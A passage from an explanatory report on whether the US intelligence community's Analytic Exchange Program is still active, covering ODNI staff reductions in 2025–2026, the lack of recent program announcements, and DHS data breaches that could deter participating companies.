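ODNI cut further into the partnerships that Haines had promoted. The office had just under 2,000 employees when the new administration took over and about 1,500 by August 2025, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). That month Director Tulsi Gabbard announced a plan called ODNI 2.0, which ODNI (2025) said would shrink the office by more than 40 percent. Gabbard abolished the External Research Council, which, according to the plan's fact sheet, had brought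 partisan politics into intelligence. The fact sheet doesn't mention the AEP and is favorable to public-private partnerships in general, so Gabbard's objection to the council is little evidence of how ODNI regards the AEP.

More cuts followed in 2026 under acting director Bill Pulte. In June, he removed roughly 50 people within days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). In late July, he announced a 30 percent staff reduction and called the latest round of terminations "near final", without disclosing how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

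### Whether the program still runs

Web and news searches turn up no AEP call for topics, application deadline or summit for 2025 or 2026, and no announcement that the program has paused or ended.

This silence is somewhat stronger evidence of a pause for the AEP than it would be for a closed program, since a normal cycle recruits volunteers and finishes with a public summit. But publicity for earlier rounds was uneven, and I&A could recruit quietly from companies that had taken part before. The staff cuts could plausibly explain a pause, though no official has cited them as the reason. The 2024 cycle is the latest known one.

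ODNI's website doesn't settle whether the AEP is still running. A page on partnerships describes the program in the present tense, but ODNI evidently wrote it for fiscal year 2024, because it asks companies for ideas for that year's first quarter. The page is on an archived version of the website, which ODNI no longer updates. ODNI archived other material there too, including *DNI Haines Remarks at National Security Data and Policy Institute Inauguration Ceremony* (Haines, 2024), so the page's presence in the archive isn't a sign that ODNI dropped the program.

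Any future round would also have to deal with two security failures at DHS. Hackers breached the Homeland Security Information Network, which companies and agencies use to share sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It's unclear whether topic teams ever kept drafts there, but the AEP's volunteers work with the same kind of material. A company already reluctant to describe its weaknesses now has a better reason to refuse.

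In October a separate leak exposed contact details of intelligence personnel, which criminals or foreign services could use to send them convincing messages, as DiMolfetta (2026) explained in *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel*. An impostor might also use the details to pose as an I&A analyst and invite a company's fraud expert to join a team. It would be wise for companies to confirm such an invitation through a DHS contact they already know.
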